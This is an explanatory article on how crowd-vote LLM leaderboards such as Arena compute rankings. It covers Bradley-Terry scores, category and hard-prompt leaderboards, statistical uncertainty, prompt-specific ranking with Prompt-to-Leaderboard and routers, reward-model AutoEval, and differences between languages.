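Even a perfect fit to the votes would not show which models users need. In *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues (2026) compare two imaginary crowds choosing among six models, a to f. In the first crowd, 60% of people rank the models from a to f and the other 40% rank them in reverse. The second crowd has ten equal groups with more varied rankings, arranged so that every pair of models has the same win rates as in the first. Any method that uses only those win rates must rank the models the same way for both crowds, and Bradley-Terry ranks them from a to f. The top three then include everyone's favourite in the second crowd, but they are the three models that 40% of the first crowd like least.

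### A test with similar models

Arena's votes break the one-score rule in at least one measurable way. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) tested the rule on the 2023–24 log of 1.8 million votes, covering 129 models. They labelled each pair as two versions of the same model, two sizes from the same generation, two other models from one company, or unrelated models, then checked whether votes between related models were more one-sided than the scores implied.

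Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their 7,797 head-to-head votes with a winner. Their results against the same other opponents implied a win rate of only 60.3%. On the Arena scale, the larger model's lead is 105 points based on the direct votes and 73 points based on the indirect ones.

To measure this across the whole log, Bakshi and colleagues fitted multipliers to the score gaps between related models. If one score per model were enough, every multiplier would be 1. They dropped ties and pairs with fewer than 50 remaining votes, which left 2,650 pairs and 1.14 million votes.

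| Relationship | Multiplier | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Two versions of one model | 1.37 | 1.20 to 1.76 |
| Two sizes of one generation | 1.26 | 1.14 to 1.34 |
| Other models from one company | 1.12 | 1.01 to 1.19 |

A multiplier of 1.37 turns a predicted 55% into 57% and a predicted 70% into 76%. Chance is unlikely to explain the multipliers, since all three intervals exclude 1 even after allowing for differences between whole families of models. LMArena's smaller 2025 release also gave multipliers above 1 (1.24, 1.15 and 1.17). Arena's half-win rule for ties lowers the 2024 multipliers to 1.19, 1.10 and 1.06, partly because related models tie more often.

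Different tastes among voters could produce this pattern. Suppose that model A1 is half a unit better than its sibling A2 for every voter, and that A2 and an unrelated model C are equally good on average. Half of voters love the style that A1 and A2 share, which adds 3 units to both models, and the other half dislike it, which subtracts 3 units from both. A2 then wins 50% of votes against C and A1 wins 52%, so A1 seems barely better than A2 when each is compared with C. In a direct match between A1 and A2, the shared style cancels out and A1 wins 62%.

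But the pattern would also appear if all voters had the same taste. When two answers are nearly alike, a voter compares them on the few details that differ, so a small improvement may be easier to see. Bakshi and colleagues found that votes were more decisive when the answers were worded similarly, which fits this explanation. Differences in taste could also explain the finding, because models from one family write alike and also share the qualities that voters disagree about. The researchers conclude that Arena's data cannot separate the two explanations.

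Differences between prompts are a third possible explanation. When Bakshi and colleagues sorted the 2025 prompts into 20 topics and let the scores vary by topic, the multipliers rose slightly. Broad topics therefore do not explain the effect, though finer differences between prompts might.

In a separate experiment, four AI judges chose among two or three answers to each of 200 Arena prompts. When all prompts were pooled, adding a near-copy of a model took votes mainly from that model, shifting the log-odds by 0.10. Within single prompts, the shift was 0.03, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.09. This suggests that similar models tend to do well and badly on the same prompts, and that pooling the prompts creates part of the apparent effect, at least for AI judges.

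The violation hardly affects the ranking itself. About 89% of the votes in the 2024 log were between unrelated models. Correcting for family relationships moved models by 2.2 points on average and none by more than 8, and no two models from the same family changed places. The violation is a bigger concern for developers who use the scores to judge whether a new version beats the old one. On votes that Bakshi and colleagues had kept out of the fit, the predicted log-odds between related models were about 9% too close to even. A few hundred direct votes between the two versions would be a better guide than the scores.

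### The case for the pooled ranking

Chiang and colleagues define Arena's scores as the Bradley-Terry scores that best fit the votes when all pairs of models are weighted equally, a definition that doesn't require the Bradley-Terry model to be true. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) makes explicit that the scores are also defined for a fixed distribution of prompts.

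Together with the Borda result, this means that the pooled ranking orders the models by how often each would win against a randomly chosen rival on the list, averaged over the people and prompts that the arena receives. This is a reasonable thing to measure, and it does not require voters to agree.

The order is less sensitive to the prompt mix than the example of A and B suggests, because each model wins one category in that example. If we sort all prompts into separate categories and A has a higher average win rate than B in every one, A also has a higher average win rate on any mix of them. The prompt mix can decide the order of two models only when each does better than the other in some categories, and this is most likely to matter when they are close overall.

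Pooling also makes a ranking more precise. Sargent and colleagues found that the first-placed model on Arena's math leaderboard in October 2026 could have ranked anywhere from 1 to 29. A ranking that suits the user's task may be too uncertain to use, and the more precise pooled ranking is based on a mix of voters and prompts that may not match the user's needs.

The defence is weakest where it relies on a fixed mix. The mix depends on who visits Arena, and it changes over time, as the falling share of English prompts shows. If two models differed by language as much as A and B do by topic, a shift of 20 percentage points in the language mix would move their gap by about 25 points. The list of rival models also changes, which changes what an average win rate means.

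A software company that knows its own mix of prompts could repeat the calculation for A and B using that mix. It would need the win rates for each kind of prompt, which the pooled score does not contain.

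## How do category and hard-prompt leaderboards work, and what do they change?

Arena publishes separate rankings for coding, creative writing and many other kinds of prompt, so a software company can get some idea of how models would rank on its own mix of prompts without collecting any votes. Each category leaderboard is closer to some users' needs than the pooled ranking, but is based on fewer votes.

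### From label to leaderboard

A language model reads each prompt and decides which labels apply, but it does not judge the answers. To make the coding leaderboard, Arena fits a new Bradley-Terry model using only the votes on prompts with the coding label. According to LMArena's *Re-introducing Vision Arena Categories*, the method is otherwise the same as for the overall ranking, and a prompt can have several labels or none. One vote on a difficult request for code therefore counts on the overall, coding and hard-prompt leaderboards.

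Each leaderboard's scores come from a separate fit, so a model's score can be compared only with other models' scores on the same leaderboard. On November 22, 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 trailed Gemini 4 Carbon by 31 points on hard prompts and 25 points overall. It was further behind on hard prompts even though its own score was higher there (1,516, compared with 1,502 overall).

Mislabelled prompts make a category's ranking look more like the overall ranking. Llama 3 70B, Arena's old labeller, was correct for 57% of the prompts it labelled as instruction following. A model with a 30-point lead on real instruction-following prompts and no lead on the others would have had a lead of about 17 points on the category leaderboard. At the newer labeller's 89%, the lead would be about 27 points.

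Arena can also relabel prompts after people have voted. In October 2025, it removed prompts that only resembled code, such as text with formatting marks, from the coding category and applied the new rule to old votes too. A model's coding rank could therefore change without any new votes.

### What counts as a hard prompt

Li, Chiang and Dunlap created the best-known category, Hard Prompts, by having Llama 3 70B check more than a million prompts against seven criteria (*Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena*, 2024).

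| Criterion | What the labeller checks |
|---|---|
| Specificity | Does the prompt ask for a specific output? |
| Domain knowledge | Does it cover one or more particular fields? |
| Complexity | Does it have several steps, parts or variables? |
| Problem-solving | Does the AI have to solve a problem? |
| Creativity | Does it call for a creative approach? |
| Technical accuracy | Does the answer have to be technically correct? |
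| Real-world application | Does it relate to a practical use? |

A prompt's hardness score was the number of criteria it met, and prompts that scored six or more went into the category. About 20% of prompts qualified. In Li and colleagues' examples, "hello" scored zero, "what is cake" scored one, and a request for the opening of a story about a man sent back to the 1930s with his iPhone scored three. A request for a lettuce fertiliser recipe with exact amounts scored six. The only example that met all seven was a request for a Python script whose lines rhyme in pairs when read aloud.

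This procedure does not test whether models find the prompt difficult. One of the examples with a score of six is an integral that appears in many textbooks. The threshold also favours technical requests. A prompt can miss only one criterion, so a request that needs neither problem-solving nor technical accuracy cannot qualify, however demanding the writing task is.

When the category opened in May 2024, the order of some well-known models changed. Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, was about level with the first version of GPT-4 on English prompts but well behind it on hard ones. Claude 3 Opus overtook Llama 3 70B. GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 2.1 and Microsoft's Phi-3 also gained ground. The Information reported that many models, including Gemini 1.5 Pro and Cohere's Command R+, declined markedly, while GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus held steady.

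The reported declines in score are harder to interpret than the changes in ranking. Li and colleagues held GPT-4's score fixed in their main comparison, so if GPT-4 was unusually good at hard prompts, every other model would have seemed to get worse. In a second comparison, they instead fixed the score of Mixtral 8x7B, an older open model. The choice of which model to fix doesn't affect whether Llama 3 8B ranks ahead of GPT-4.

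### First for stories, fourteenth for hard prompts

Top models still rank differently across categories. Here are the positions of two leading models on Arena's leaderboards for creative writing, all text prompts and hard prompts on November 22, 2026.

| Leaderboard | Votes | Claude Fable 5.2 | Gemini 4 Carbon | Fable's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creative writing | 1,508,322 | 1st (1,525) | 4th (1,518) | +7 |
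| All text prompts | 9,241,799 | 8th (1,502) | 1st (1,527) | −25 |
| Hard prompts | 4,463,398 | 14th (1,516) | 1st (1,547) | −31 |

Hard prompts accounted for 48% of all votes, partly because Arena had changed its labeller and added a source of harder prompts. Because the overall ranking includes these votes, comparing it with the hard-prompt ranking understates the difference between hard and other prompts. Fable trails by 25 points overall and 31 on hard prompts, so it must trail by about 19 on the remaining prompts. Its deficit is therefore about 12 points larger on hard prompts than on other prompts, twice the 6-point difference in the table.

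Even the 38-point swing between creative writing and hard prompts may be partly due to chance. The leading text model had about 4,300 votes that month. If those votes were split in the average proportions, about 700 would be on creative writing and 2,100 on hard prompts. If Fable had similar numbers of votes, the swing would have a margin of error of roughly 40 points. A reader who wants help writing a novel has some reason to try Fable first, but little reason to rule out Carbon.

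### Expert prompts and occupations

By late 2025, about a third of Arena's prompts counted as hard, so they were no longer a small, unusual group. In November 2025, Arena introduced a stricter category, Arena Expert, which includes only the 5.5% of prompts selected for depth of reasoning and specificity.

Arena launched eight occupational leaderboards at the same time:

- software and IT services
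- writing, literature and language
- life, physical and social science
- entertainment, sports and media
- business, management and financial operations
- mathematical
- legal and government
- medicine and healthcare

Arena's own account of how it selects votes for Arena Expert refers only to the prompt, so a student who pastes in a medical exam question can count as an expert, while a surgeon who asks for a birthday rhyme will not. The student's vote also counts on the medicine leaderboard. The leaderboards' names nevertheless suggest that professionals cast the votes, and LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* encourages this reading by describing Arena Expert as the hardest prompts from expert users and attributing its results to experts' higher standards.

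Scale Labs, the research arm of the data company Scale AI, instead classified the users themselves. It took their latest job titles from their résumés, had a language model sort the titles into 12 professions, and matched these to 108,176 prompts from the company's own arena. This method has the opposite weakness, because it groups a lawyer's question about pasta with lawyers' questions about law. But it allows researchers to compare lawyers with nurses, which Arena's occupational labels don't.

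The expert label is still useful for showing where models disappoint people. In *What Do Models Still Suck At?*, Gostev (2026) measured how often voters chose "both are bad" in battles between the top 25 models. Of nearly six million prompts, about 40,000 were labeled expert and came from these battles. On expert software prompts, the share of "both are bad" votes fell from 23.5% in spring 2024 to 13% in early 2026. It also fell sharply for quantitative prompts, but less for medicine, finance and law.

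Arena scores are relative, so they can't show this. Gostev compared strong models from different periods, so the falling rates are consistent with Chen and colleagues' finding that voters became harsher towards the same pairs of models. Gostev also warns that users now ask harder questions, so a flat line for law could hide some improvement.

### Do expert prompts favour models that think?

Thinking models, also called reasoning models, work through a problem in a long hidden text before they answer. LMArena tested whether they do better on expert prompts, using style-controlled scores from December 1, 2025. For each of the 139 models with at least 1,300 points (42 thinking models and 97 others), it subtracted the model's general score from its expert score.

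The median difference was +15 for thinking models and −9 for the others. The 24-point gap is more meaningful than the plus and minus signs, which depend on each leaderboard's zero point. Individual models varied far more. Claude Opus 4.5 gained 85 points without thinking and 52 with it, while xAI's Grok 4.1 lost 25 and OpenAI's o1-preview, a thinking model, lost 11.

Opus 4.5 and Grok 4.1 scored almost the same on general prompts, at 1,460 and 1,465, but Opus led by 105 points on expert prompts. That lead implies that users would prefer Opus about 65% of the time on expert prompts, whereas the general scores imply a nearly even split.

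LMArena's comparison doesn't show that thinking caused the gap between thinking and non-thinking models, because differences in age and size could produce much of it. Newer models also did better on expert prompts, and the non-thinking group contains many older ones, such as GPT-4o. Google's thinking models averaged +16 and its others −29, but the others include its small Gemma models, which lost between 33 and 70 points.

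Comparing the same model with and without thinking is fairer, though it needs more votes. Opus 4.5 joined the leaderboard on November 26, only five days before LMArena took its data. If it had 5,000 votes by then, about 275 would have been on expert prompts, giving an interval of roughly ±39 points. A gain of 85 points is too large to be due to chance alone, but the 33-point gap between the two versions could be.

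Arena's hard-prompt ranking a year later supports this reading. The thinking version of Opus 4.5 ranked 37th and the ordinary version 41st, so there was no sign that thinking hurt. The contrast with Grok 4.1 remained. Without thinking, Opus ranked higher on hard prompts (41st) than overall (54th), while Grok ranked lower on hard prompts (85th) than overall (69th).

### GPT-5 and the effort setting

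A model can rank lower in everyday chats when it thinks more. Scale AI's arena, Showdown, lets people choose between two answers during their ordinary conversations. In November 2025, Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5 had done surprisingly badly there, and that it did worse with more thinking effort. GPT-5 Chat, the version without thinking, tied for first place.

| GPT-5's thinking effort | Rank of 22, with style control | Rank of 22, without | Coding rank of 18 | Non-coding rank of 18 |
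|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 14 | 18 | 8 | 10 |
| Medium | 19 | 18 | 16 | 14 |
| High | 21 | 20 | 18 | 17 |

Scale AI first suspected that the mix of prompts might explain GPT-5's ranking, because OpenAI had designed this version largely for programming. But ranking the models on coding prompts alone hardly improved GPT-5's position. Its low setting ranked two places higher on coding prompts than on other prompts, while its higher settings ranked lower. These results don't show that GPT-5 was bad at programming, because people who ask a chatbot about code may want something different from developers who build GPT-5 into their own software.

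To test whether people judge models differently in the middle of a chat than when they set out to test them, Scale AI also asked annotators to write prompts specifically to compare GPT-5 with twelve rivals. It collected between 55 and 84 votes against each. GPT-5 won only 25% against Gemini 2.5 Flash and 26% against Claude Opus 4.1. Its results against o3 (45%), Llama 4 Maverick (46%) and o4-mini (53%) are too close to 50% for so few votes to show which model people preferred.

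The same leaderboard has five Claude models in versions with and without thinking. With style control, the version without thinking ranked higher every time.

| Model | Rank without thinking | Rank with thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 4 | 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4 | 11 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8 | 12 |

Without style control, the two versions of Sonnet 4.5 tied and Haiku 4.5 did slightly better with thinking, so the pattern depends partly on that adjustment. Scale's earlier *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* concluded more cautiously that thinking brought no consistent advantage in everyday conversation.

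This is compatible with LMArena's result, because LMArena measured how much models gain when prompts become more demanding. A thinking model can gain a lot and still lose to its faster counterpart on a request for a dinner recipe.

### The price of a narrow category

Suppose the software company mainly needs SQL, a language for querying databases. In *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that SQL made up 0.6% of Arena's prompts and estimated that a stable ranking needs 3,000 to 5,000 votes. Getting that many SQL votes would require 500,000 to 830,000 votes across all topics, which they round up to about a million. Collecting them would take months, and a ranking for one kind of SQL query would take even longer. They instead predict rankings for rare prompts from votes on other prompts.

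Even 5,000 votes would leave a lot of uncertainty. In Arena's published tables, a model's interval is roughly ±650 points divided by the square root of its vote count. Three text leaderboards from late 2025 illustrate this: a large and a small one from October 16, and another small one from December 21.

| Votes on the leaderboard | Votes for the leading model | Its published interval | Interval by the rule |
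|---|---|---|---|
| 1,324,542 | 9,408 | ±7 | ±7 |
| 45,352 | 635 | ±27 | ±26 |
| 52,096 | 179 | ±47 | ±49 |

Frick and colleagues worked with 130 models. Since each vote compares two models, 5,000 votes would give each model an average of 77 votes and an interval of about ±74 points. That interval is narrow enough to separate strong models from weak ones, but too wide to choose between two good ones.

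A company that wanted intervals of ±20 for just 20 models would need about 10,600 SQL votes among those models, or 1.8 million votes on all topics. By November 2026 Arena had 9.2 million text votes. If SQL's share had stayed the same, about 55,000 of them would be on SQL, or 260 for each of the 427 models. The average interval would still be about ±40.

Having few votes can also improve a model's best possible rank, because wide intervals overlap. On the December leaderboard, each of the first ten models could have been the best, and the first-place model could have been as low as 38th. In Scale AI's data, four models shared first place for coding and only two for everything else. GPT-5's slightly better coding rank at low effort may therefore reflect weaker evidence rather than better code.

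### Winners by chance

Arena publishes dozens of categories, and each has a leader, even when the votes cannot separate the best models. If 20 equally good models competed in 25 categories that shared no votes, luck alone would decide each first place. About 14 of the models would lead at least one category, and their developers could all announce a win.

Intervals don't solve this problem if people look at many of them. If a test wrongly finds a difference between two equal models 5% of the time, the chance of at least one false difference in 25 separate categories is 72%. Real categories overlap, which lowers that figure but also means that the same lucky votes can put a model ahead in several categories, such as coding, hard prompts and software.

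New models are especially likely to rank first by luck, because their scores are based on few votes and so vary most. The model that led the December leaderboard had only 179 votes, while the second-place model had a nearly identical score and 425 votes.

The simplest protection is to choose the category before looking at the results. Someone who notices a surprising lead can also check whether it persists in later votes. Arena has released the full history of its leaderboards, so readers can see whether past leads lasted, although successive tables share many of the same votes.

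### The same people still judge

A category's ranking would still depend on who visits Arena and chooses to vote, even if the category were perfectly labelled and had millions of votes. The medicine leaderboard is based on votes from people who brought medical questions to a public website. They might be doctors, patients or students, and a hospital can't tell from the ranking how many were qualified to spot a dangerous mistake. Stricter selection of prompts may make this worse, because people often ask difficult questions when they don't know the answers.

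Changing the category also changes the voters, so Fable's lead in creative writing may come from better stories or from the tastes of the people who ask for them. Arena could investigate this by comparing votes from people who submitted both creative writing prompts and hard prompts. If the same people preferred Fable for stories and Carbon for hard prompts, a difference in voters could not explain the result. However, few people have cast enough votes for this comparison, and those who have are unusually keen users of the site.

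## Can a ranking be computed for a single prompt?

The narrowest possible category is a single prompt, and most prompts get only one vote, so a ranking for one prompt has to be predicted from votes on other prompts. Frick and colleagues built a system that does this, Prompt-to-Leaderboard (P2L), and released it in February 2025. It takes a prompt and returns a score for every model, even if no arena has received that prompt.

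### From text to scores

P2L starts as an ordinary small language model. Such a model condenses a text into a long list of numbers, and its last layer turns that list into a probability for each possible next word. Frick and colleagues removed this last layer and added a new one with one output for each ranked model. With 130 models on the list, the network reads the prompt once and produces 130 numbers, which serve as Bradley-Terry scores for that prompt, z:

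P(A beats B on prompt z) = 1 / (1 + e^(b(z) − a(z)))

This is the ordinary formula, except that the scores a and b can now change with the prompt.

Frick and colleagues trained the network on up to 1.5 million Arena votes. For each vote, the network uses the prompt to score the two models, and the formula turns those scores into each model's probability of winning. Training then adjusts the network slightly to raise the actual winner's probability. One vote per prompt is enough because the network represents similar prompts in similar ways, so a vote on one broken database query also shifts the predictions for others.

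The pooled ranking is a special case of P2L. If the network ignored the prompt and always returned the same 130 scores, training it would be the same as an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit, which finds the fixed scores that make the recorded votes most probable. So if P2L predicts new votes better than the pooled ranking, the improvement must come from the text of the prompts.

### Ties and bad answers

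Frick and colleagues also trained versions of P2L that predict all four voting options instead of treating ties as half-wins. These build on the Rao-Kupper model of 1967, which adds a number η for how readily voters declare a tie. If A and B now stand for the two models' strengths on a prompt, e^a(z) and e^b(z), the chances are

P(A wins) = A / (A + ηB + 1)

P(B wins) = B / (B + ηA + 1)

P(both bad) = 1 / (A + B + 1)

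and the remaining probability goes to "tie". At η = 1 there are no ties, and a higher η makes them more common.

Suppose both models have a strength of 2 on some prompt and η is 1.5. Each model then wins a third of the votes, 20% of votes are "both are bad" and 13% are ties. If both strengths double to 4, the "both are bad" share falls to 11%.

In the ordinary Bradley-Terry model, doubling both strengths would not change the predicted votes, so the operators have to choose the zero point, whereas here the votes determine it. The 1 in each formula acts like a third competitor with a fixed strength, and "both are bad" counts as a win for it. If every model scores low on a prompt, voters would probably reject all of their answers, which an ordinary leaderboard cannot show.

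However, the anchor shifts if voters' standards change. Given the drift that Chen and colleagues found, a general fall in these scores could reflect stricter voters rather than worse answers.

### Combining many prompts

A company with a few hundred typical requests will want one ranking for all of them, but averaging each model's scores across the prompts gives the wrong answer. Suppose model A leads model B by 300 points on half of the prompts and trails by 100 on the other half. Its average lead is 100 points, which corresponds to 64% of the votes. But A should win 85% of the votes in the first half and 36% in the second, or 60% overall, which corresponds to a lead of only 74 points. Large leads count for too much in an average of scores because the logistic curve flattens.

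Frick and colleagues therefore average the predicted win rates and then fit new Bradley-Terry scores to the averages. Averaged win rates, like those of a mixed crowd, usually don't follow the logistic formula exactly, so the refit finds the scores that match them most closely. Arena's pooled ranking relies on the same approximation, so a P2L ranking for a representative sample of Arena's prompts should be close to the pooled one.

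### How good the predictions are

Frick and colleagues tested P2L on 41,507 votes they had kept out of training. The pooled ranking did better than guessing, and P2L beat the pooled ranking by several times that margin.

The pooled ranking is an easy baseline to beat in this comparison. The usual penalty for a prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual result. Always predicting 50% gives an average penalty of 0.693, and if two models are 50 points apart, predicting the correct 57% lowers it only to 0.683. A gain several times as large can still leave most individual votes hard to predict. But the result shows that the prompt carries a lot of information that the pooled ranking discards, and the predictions kept improving as Frick and colleagues used more votes and larger networks.

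"Prompt-to-Leaderboard" also tested whether P2L could reproduce Arena's category leaderboards, which come from actual votes. Predictions for 100 to 250 prompts from a category were enough to recover its ranking. A software company could use such predictions instead of waiting for thousands of votes on its own kind of prompt.

However, Arena's categories are broad and well represented in the training data, and a narrow topic is a harder test. At 0.6% of prompts, SQL would account for about 9,000 of the 1.5 million votes, or roughly 140 for each of the 130 models. P2L therefore has to rely partly on what it has learned from other programming prompts. That is reasonable if models that are good at Python are also good at SQL, but the predicted ranking looks equally exact either way.

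### A router that beats its own models

A router is a program that passes each prompt to one of several models. P2L can act as a router by choosing the model with the highest predicted score, or the best model within the user's budget. NVIDIA, which supplied computing hardware for a later version of P2L, gives the example of a budget of $5 an hour.

In January 2025 Frick and colleagues entered a P2L router in Arena's battles as if it were a single model. The router took first place with 1389 points, while the best of the models it could choose from had 1364. A lead of 25 points corresponds to about 54% of the votes in a direct match. The gap in the worst category was 51 points, which suggests that routing helps most by avoiding a model's weak spots.

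This result is some of the best evidence that differences between prompts are real. If each model had the same chance of winning whatever the prompt, a router's win rate would be a weighted average of its models' win rates, which cannot exceed the best model's. A router that had learned only noise would do worse than its best model, because it would send some prompts to weaker ones. The votes on the router were also new, so it could not have benefited from memorising old results.

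Even modest differences between prompt types can let a router outrank both of the models it chooses between. In the earlier example, A beats B on 60% of coding prompts and 42% of creative-writing prompts. If each kind makes up half of the total, a router that uses A for coding and B for creative writing will tie with B on creative writing and beat it on 60% of the coding prompts. Counting ties as half, the router gets 55% of the votes against B, which is a lead of 35 Elo points. By the same arithmetic, it leads A by 28.

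But the router's success doesn't show why the prompt matters. A request full of programming jargon describes a task and also gives clues about the person who wrote it. P2L may have learned that Claude is better at a certain kind of coding problem, or that people who write in a certain way like Claude's answers, and either would raise the router's score.

The router succeeded at winning votes, which is not quite the same as giving correct answers. Frick and colleagues therefore tested it on LiveBench, a benchmark whose answers a program can check. The router's choices carried over reasonably well to these questions, which the crowd had neither written nor judged.

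### Arena's own router

On February 4, 2026, Arena released a commercial router called Max, based on more than 5 million votes. A test version had scored 1500 in battle mode, ranking first overall and in every major category, including coding, math and expert prompts. A second version, which also took speed into account, scored 1495 and began its answers more than 16 seconds sooner than the next-best model. Arena made the faster version the default in its ordinary chat, which seems sensible, since users are more likely to notice a 16-second difference in waiting time than a five-point difference in score.

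The first-place score needs a small downward adjustment, because Arena had launched six experimental versions in December 2025 alone, and the best of several similar entries has usually had some luck. On fixed benchmarks, Max performed about as well as the leading models but no better, as one would expect from a router trained on preferences, although Arena had not tuned Max for those tests.

In May 2026 Arena extended Max to images, web search and front-end code, and published some details of Max's choices. For questions about images, Max sent 62% of prompts to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Chat and finished 3 points ahead of the best single model. Arena attributes a gain of 12 points to the other 38%. If that means Max scored 12 points more than GPT-5.2 Chat would have scored alone, Max did about 32 points better than GPT-5.2 Chat would have on the prompts it sent elsewhere.

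The 3-point lead is much smaller than the 25-point lead of January 2025, but the two aren't directly comparable, because this version of Max gave up some quality for speed and handled a different kind of prompt. In both image-editing arenas, Max came second to a model it could have chosen for every prompt, but it again saved a lot of time. The comparisons also cover only the models available to Max when Arena last trained it, so a newer model could already have been better than all of them.

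Lower cost may turn out to be a stronger argument for routing than better performance. When Arena extended Max in October 2026 to tasks that AI agents carry out over many steps, it advertised savings of 37% compared with top models but described the performance only as "frontier".

### How many of the differences are certain?

P2L returns a score for each model without an interval around it, so a user cannot tell how certain the score is. Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai (2026) worked out intervals for a simpler method in *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification*. They described each prompt by ten yes-or-no tags, such as "code", "creativity" and "math", and let each tag raise or lower a model's score. They then used Arena's release of about 140,000 votes to estimate the range of ranks consistent with the data for each of ten well-known models.

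Most of the ranges are very wide. For prompts with exactly one tag, the range covered at least seven of the ten places in 60 of the 100 combinations of model and tag. OpenAI's o3, for example, ranked fourth on prompts about real-world problems but could have been anywhere from first to ninth. Only two combinations had a range of a single place. Grok-4 came first on prompts tagged only for specificity, and Amazon's Nova Pro came last on those tagged only for creativity.

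Some reversals were clear even so. Real prompts usually have several tags, and Avelar Menendez and colleagues tried two typical mixtures.

| Model | Complex coding | Creative tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | 10th (certain) | 1st (certain) |
| Qwen-Max | 2nd (1 to 3) | 9th (4 to 10) |

"Certain" means that the 95% interval contained a single rank. The ranges don't overlap for either model, so chance is an unlikely explanation. A company that chose Grok-4 for difficult programming because of its creative writing would have made a bad mistake. The method assumes that a tag has the same effect regardless of the prompt's other tags. If "real world" means something different for a story than for a program, the ranks for mixtures could be wrong, and the intervals don't account for that error.

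Avelar Menendez and colleagues similarly analyzed prompt length, using five older models and about 55,000 votes. For prompts of up to about 240 tokens (word fragments), GPT-4 Turbo was clearly first. Above 1,127 tokens, any of the five could have had any rank. Long prompts were presumably too rare to support a ranking, although people might want advice most for those prompts.

The researchers' method works for any set of prompt features defined in advance. *Fisher Random Walk* (2025) gives a method for testing whether one model is better than another across a chosen domain of prompts, without assuming that each model has a single overall score. Neither method gives a guarantee for P2L's predictions.

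### What one comparison adds to the text

The text of a prompt may be a poor guide to the abilities a model needs to answer it. A question labelled "mathematics" could require a memorised formula or a long proof. Wu, Silwal and Zhang (2026), in *Capturing LLM Capabilities via Evidence-Calibrated Query Clustering*, therefore group questions by both how similar their texts are and which models do well on them. Each group has its own Bradley-Terry scores, and a question can belong partly to several groups. Their method, ECC, alternates between refitting the scores and reassigning the questions until both stop changing.

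ECC can rank models for a new question using the question's text alone, or the text plus the result of one comparison between two models on that question. Wu and colleagues measured how much each approach reduced the prediction penalty, compared with one pooled ranking, on three collections of test questions.

| Test collection | Groups based on text; text only | ECC; text only | ECC; text and one comparison |
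|---|---|---|---|
| SPROUT | 10% | 12% | 26% |
| RouterBench | 7% | 8% | 31% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard v2 | 1% | 1% | 21% |

With text alone, the more elaborate groups were hardly better than topic groups. Nearly all of the gain came from the single comparison. Human-written subject labels also helped very little. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with 57 subjects, separate rankings for each subject predicted results worse than one ranking for all subjects.

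ECC also chose better models than P2L in a routing test on SPROUT, but the test favored ECC, which had seen one comparison on each question when P2L had not. The results may also not carry over to an arena, because Wu and colleagues used automatic scores instead of human votes and built the groups from seven comparisons per question, where Arena normally has one. To use the method, an arena would have to ask visitors to judge two answers before it could choose a model for them. Those judgments would reflect the visitors' taste as well as the demands of the question.

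### Models without votes

P2L has one output per model, so it cannot rank a model that was not in its training data. To include a new model, someone has to add an output, collect votes on the model and train P2L again. Grouping the questions first reduces the number of votes needed. Wu and colleagues found that ECC could place a new model using few comparisons, because it only had to learn how the model did on each group rather than on each question.

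On July 30, 2026, Arena introduced AutoEval, a system that ranks a new model before anyone has voted on it. AutoEval uses a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and an answer as input and predicts how much people will like the answer. P2L doesn't use the answers as input. Arena takes prompts and answers from real battles, has the new model answer the same prompts, and uses the reward model to compare the new answers with the existing ones. It then adds these artificial votes to the human votes on other models and calculates the scores as usual. The whole process takes less than an hour.

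Arena trained a reward model on votes up to the end of April 2026 and tested it on models that appeared later. The ranking by AutoEval score had a correlation above 0.98 with the ranking from human votes. AutoEval picked the better of two models over 90% of the time when they were more than 10 points apart, and every time when they were more than 15 points apart. It is less useful for the close comparisons between top models that developers advertise.

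Arena could also use AutoEval to answer the software company's question about SQL, since Arena can choose which prompts the reward model judges. With unlimited artificial votes, it could make the interval around each score as narrow as it liked. But those votes would not correct the reward model's mistakes about SQL, and Arena would still need some human votes on SQL to measure those mistakes.

### Two people, one prompt

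P2L takes only the prompt as input, so two people who send the same words get the same ranking. If 70% of the people who ask for help with a resignation letter always prefer model A's warm letters, and the rest always prefer model B's blunt ones, P2L can at best predict that A wins 70% of the time, a lead of 147 points. A router would then give everyone A's letter, which three in ten would like less. More votes on resignation letters would only make the 70% estimate more precise.

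The problem that Siththaranjan and colleagues found in pooled scores therefore remains within each prompt. The scores still reflect how many people prefer a model, not how strongly they prefer it. The prompt's text helps when it reveals something about the writer, for example through its language or a doctor's abbreviations, but a short, ordinary request reveals almost nothing. Frick and colleagues suggest also using a person's earlier prompts, which would give the system more information about them. Haghtalab and colleagues instead look for a single ranking in which every large group of users has a model it likes near the top.

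A ranking for a single prompt also reflects the preferences of the people who tend to send such prompts. If patients who describe chest pain vote for calm, reassuring answers, P2L will learn to rank the most reassuring model first for those prompts. The more accurately it predicts their votes, the more reliably it will recommend that model, even to patients who should be told to call an ambulance.

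## Do votes in different languages rank the models differently?

The language of a prompt is a clue to who wrote it and affects how well a model can answer. Someone who writes in Polish probably grew up in Poland, and a model has to write good Polish to answer them well.

Researchers focus on language mainly because Arena's public data contain almost nothing else about the voters. The July 2025 release (LMArena, 2025) has a number that links votes from the same session, but no age, country or profession. An older release of 33,000 conversations (LMSYS, 2023) has an anonymous number for each user, but no other information about them.

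### The case for a deep split

In *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026), Moondra, Lanka and colleagues argue that language divides Arena's voters more than anything else in the data. They took 89,193 votes with a winner and 19,375 ties from the July 2025 release, covering 52 models and 116 languages. They fitted one pooled Bradley-Terry ranking, then 388 separate rankings, one for each language, language family (such as Slavic or Romance), task, or combination of these with at least 50 votes.

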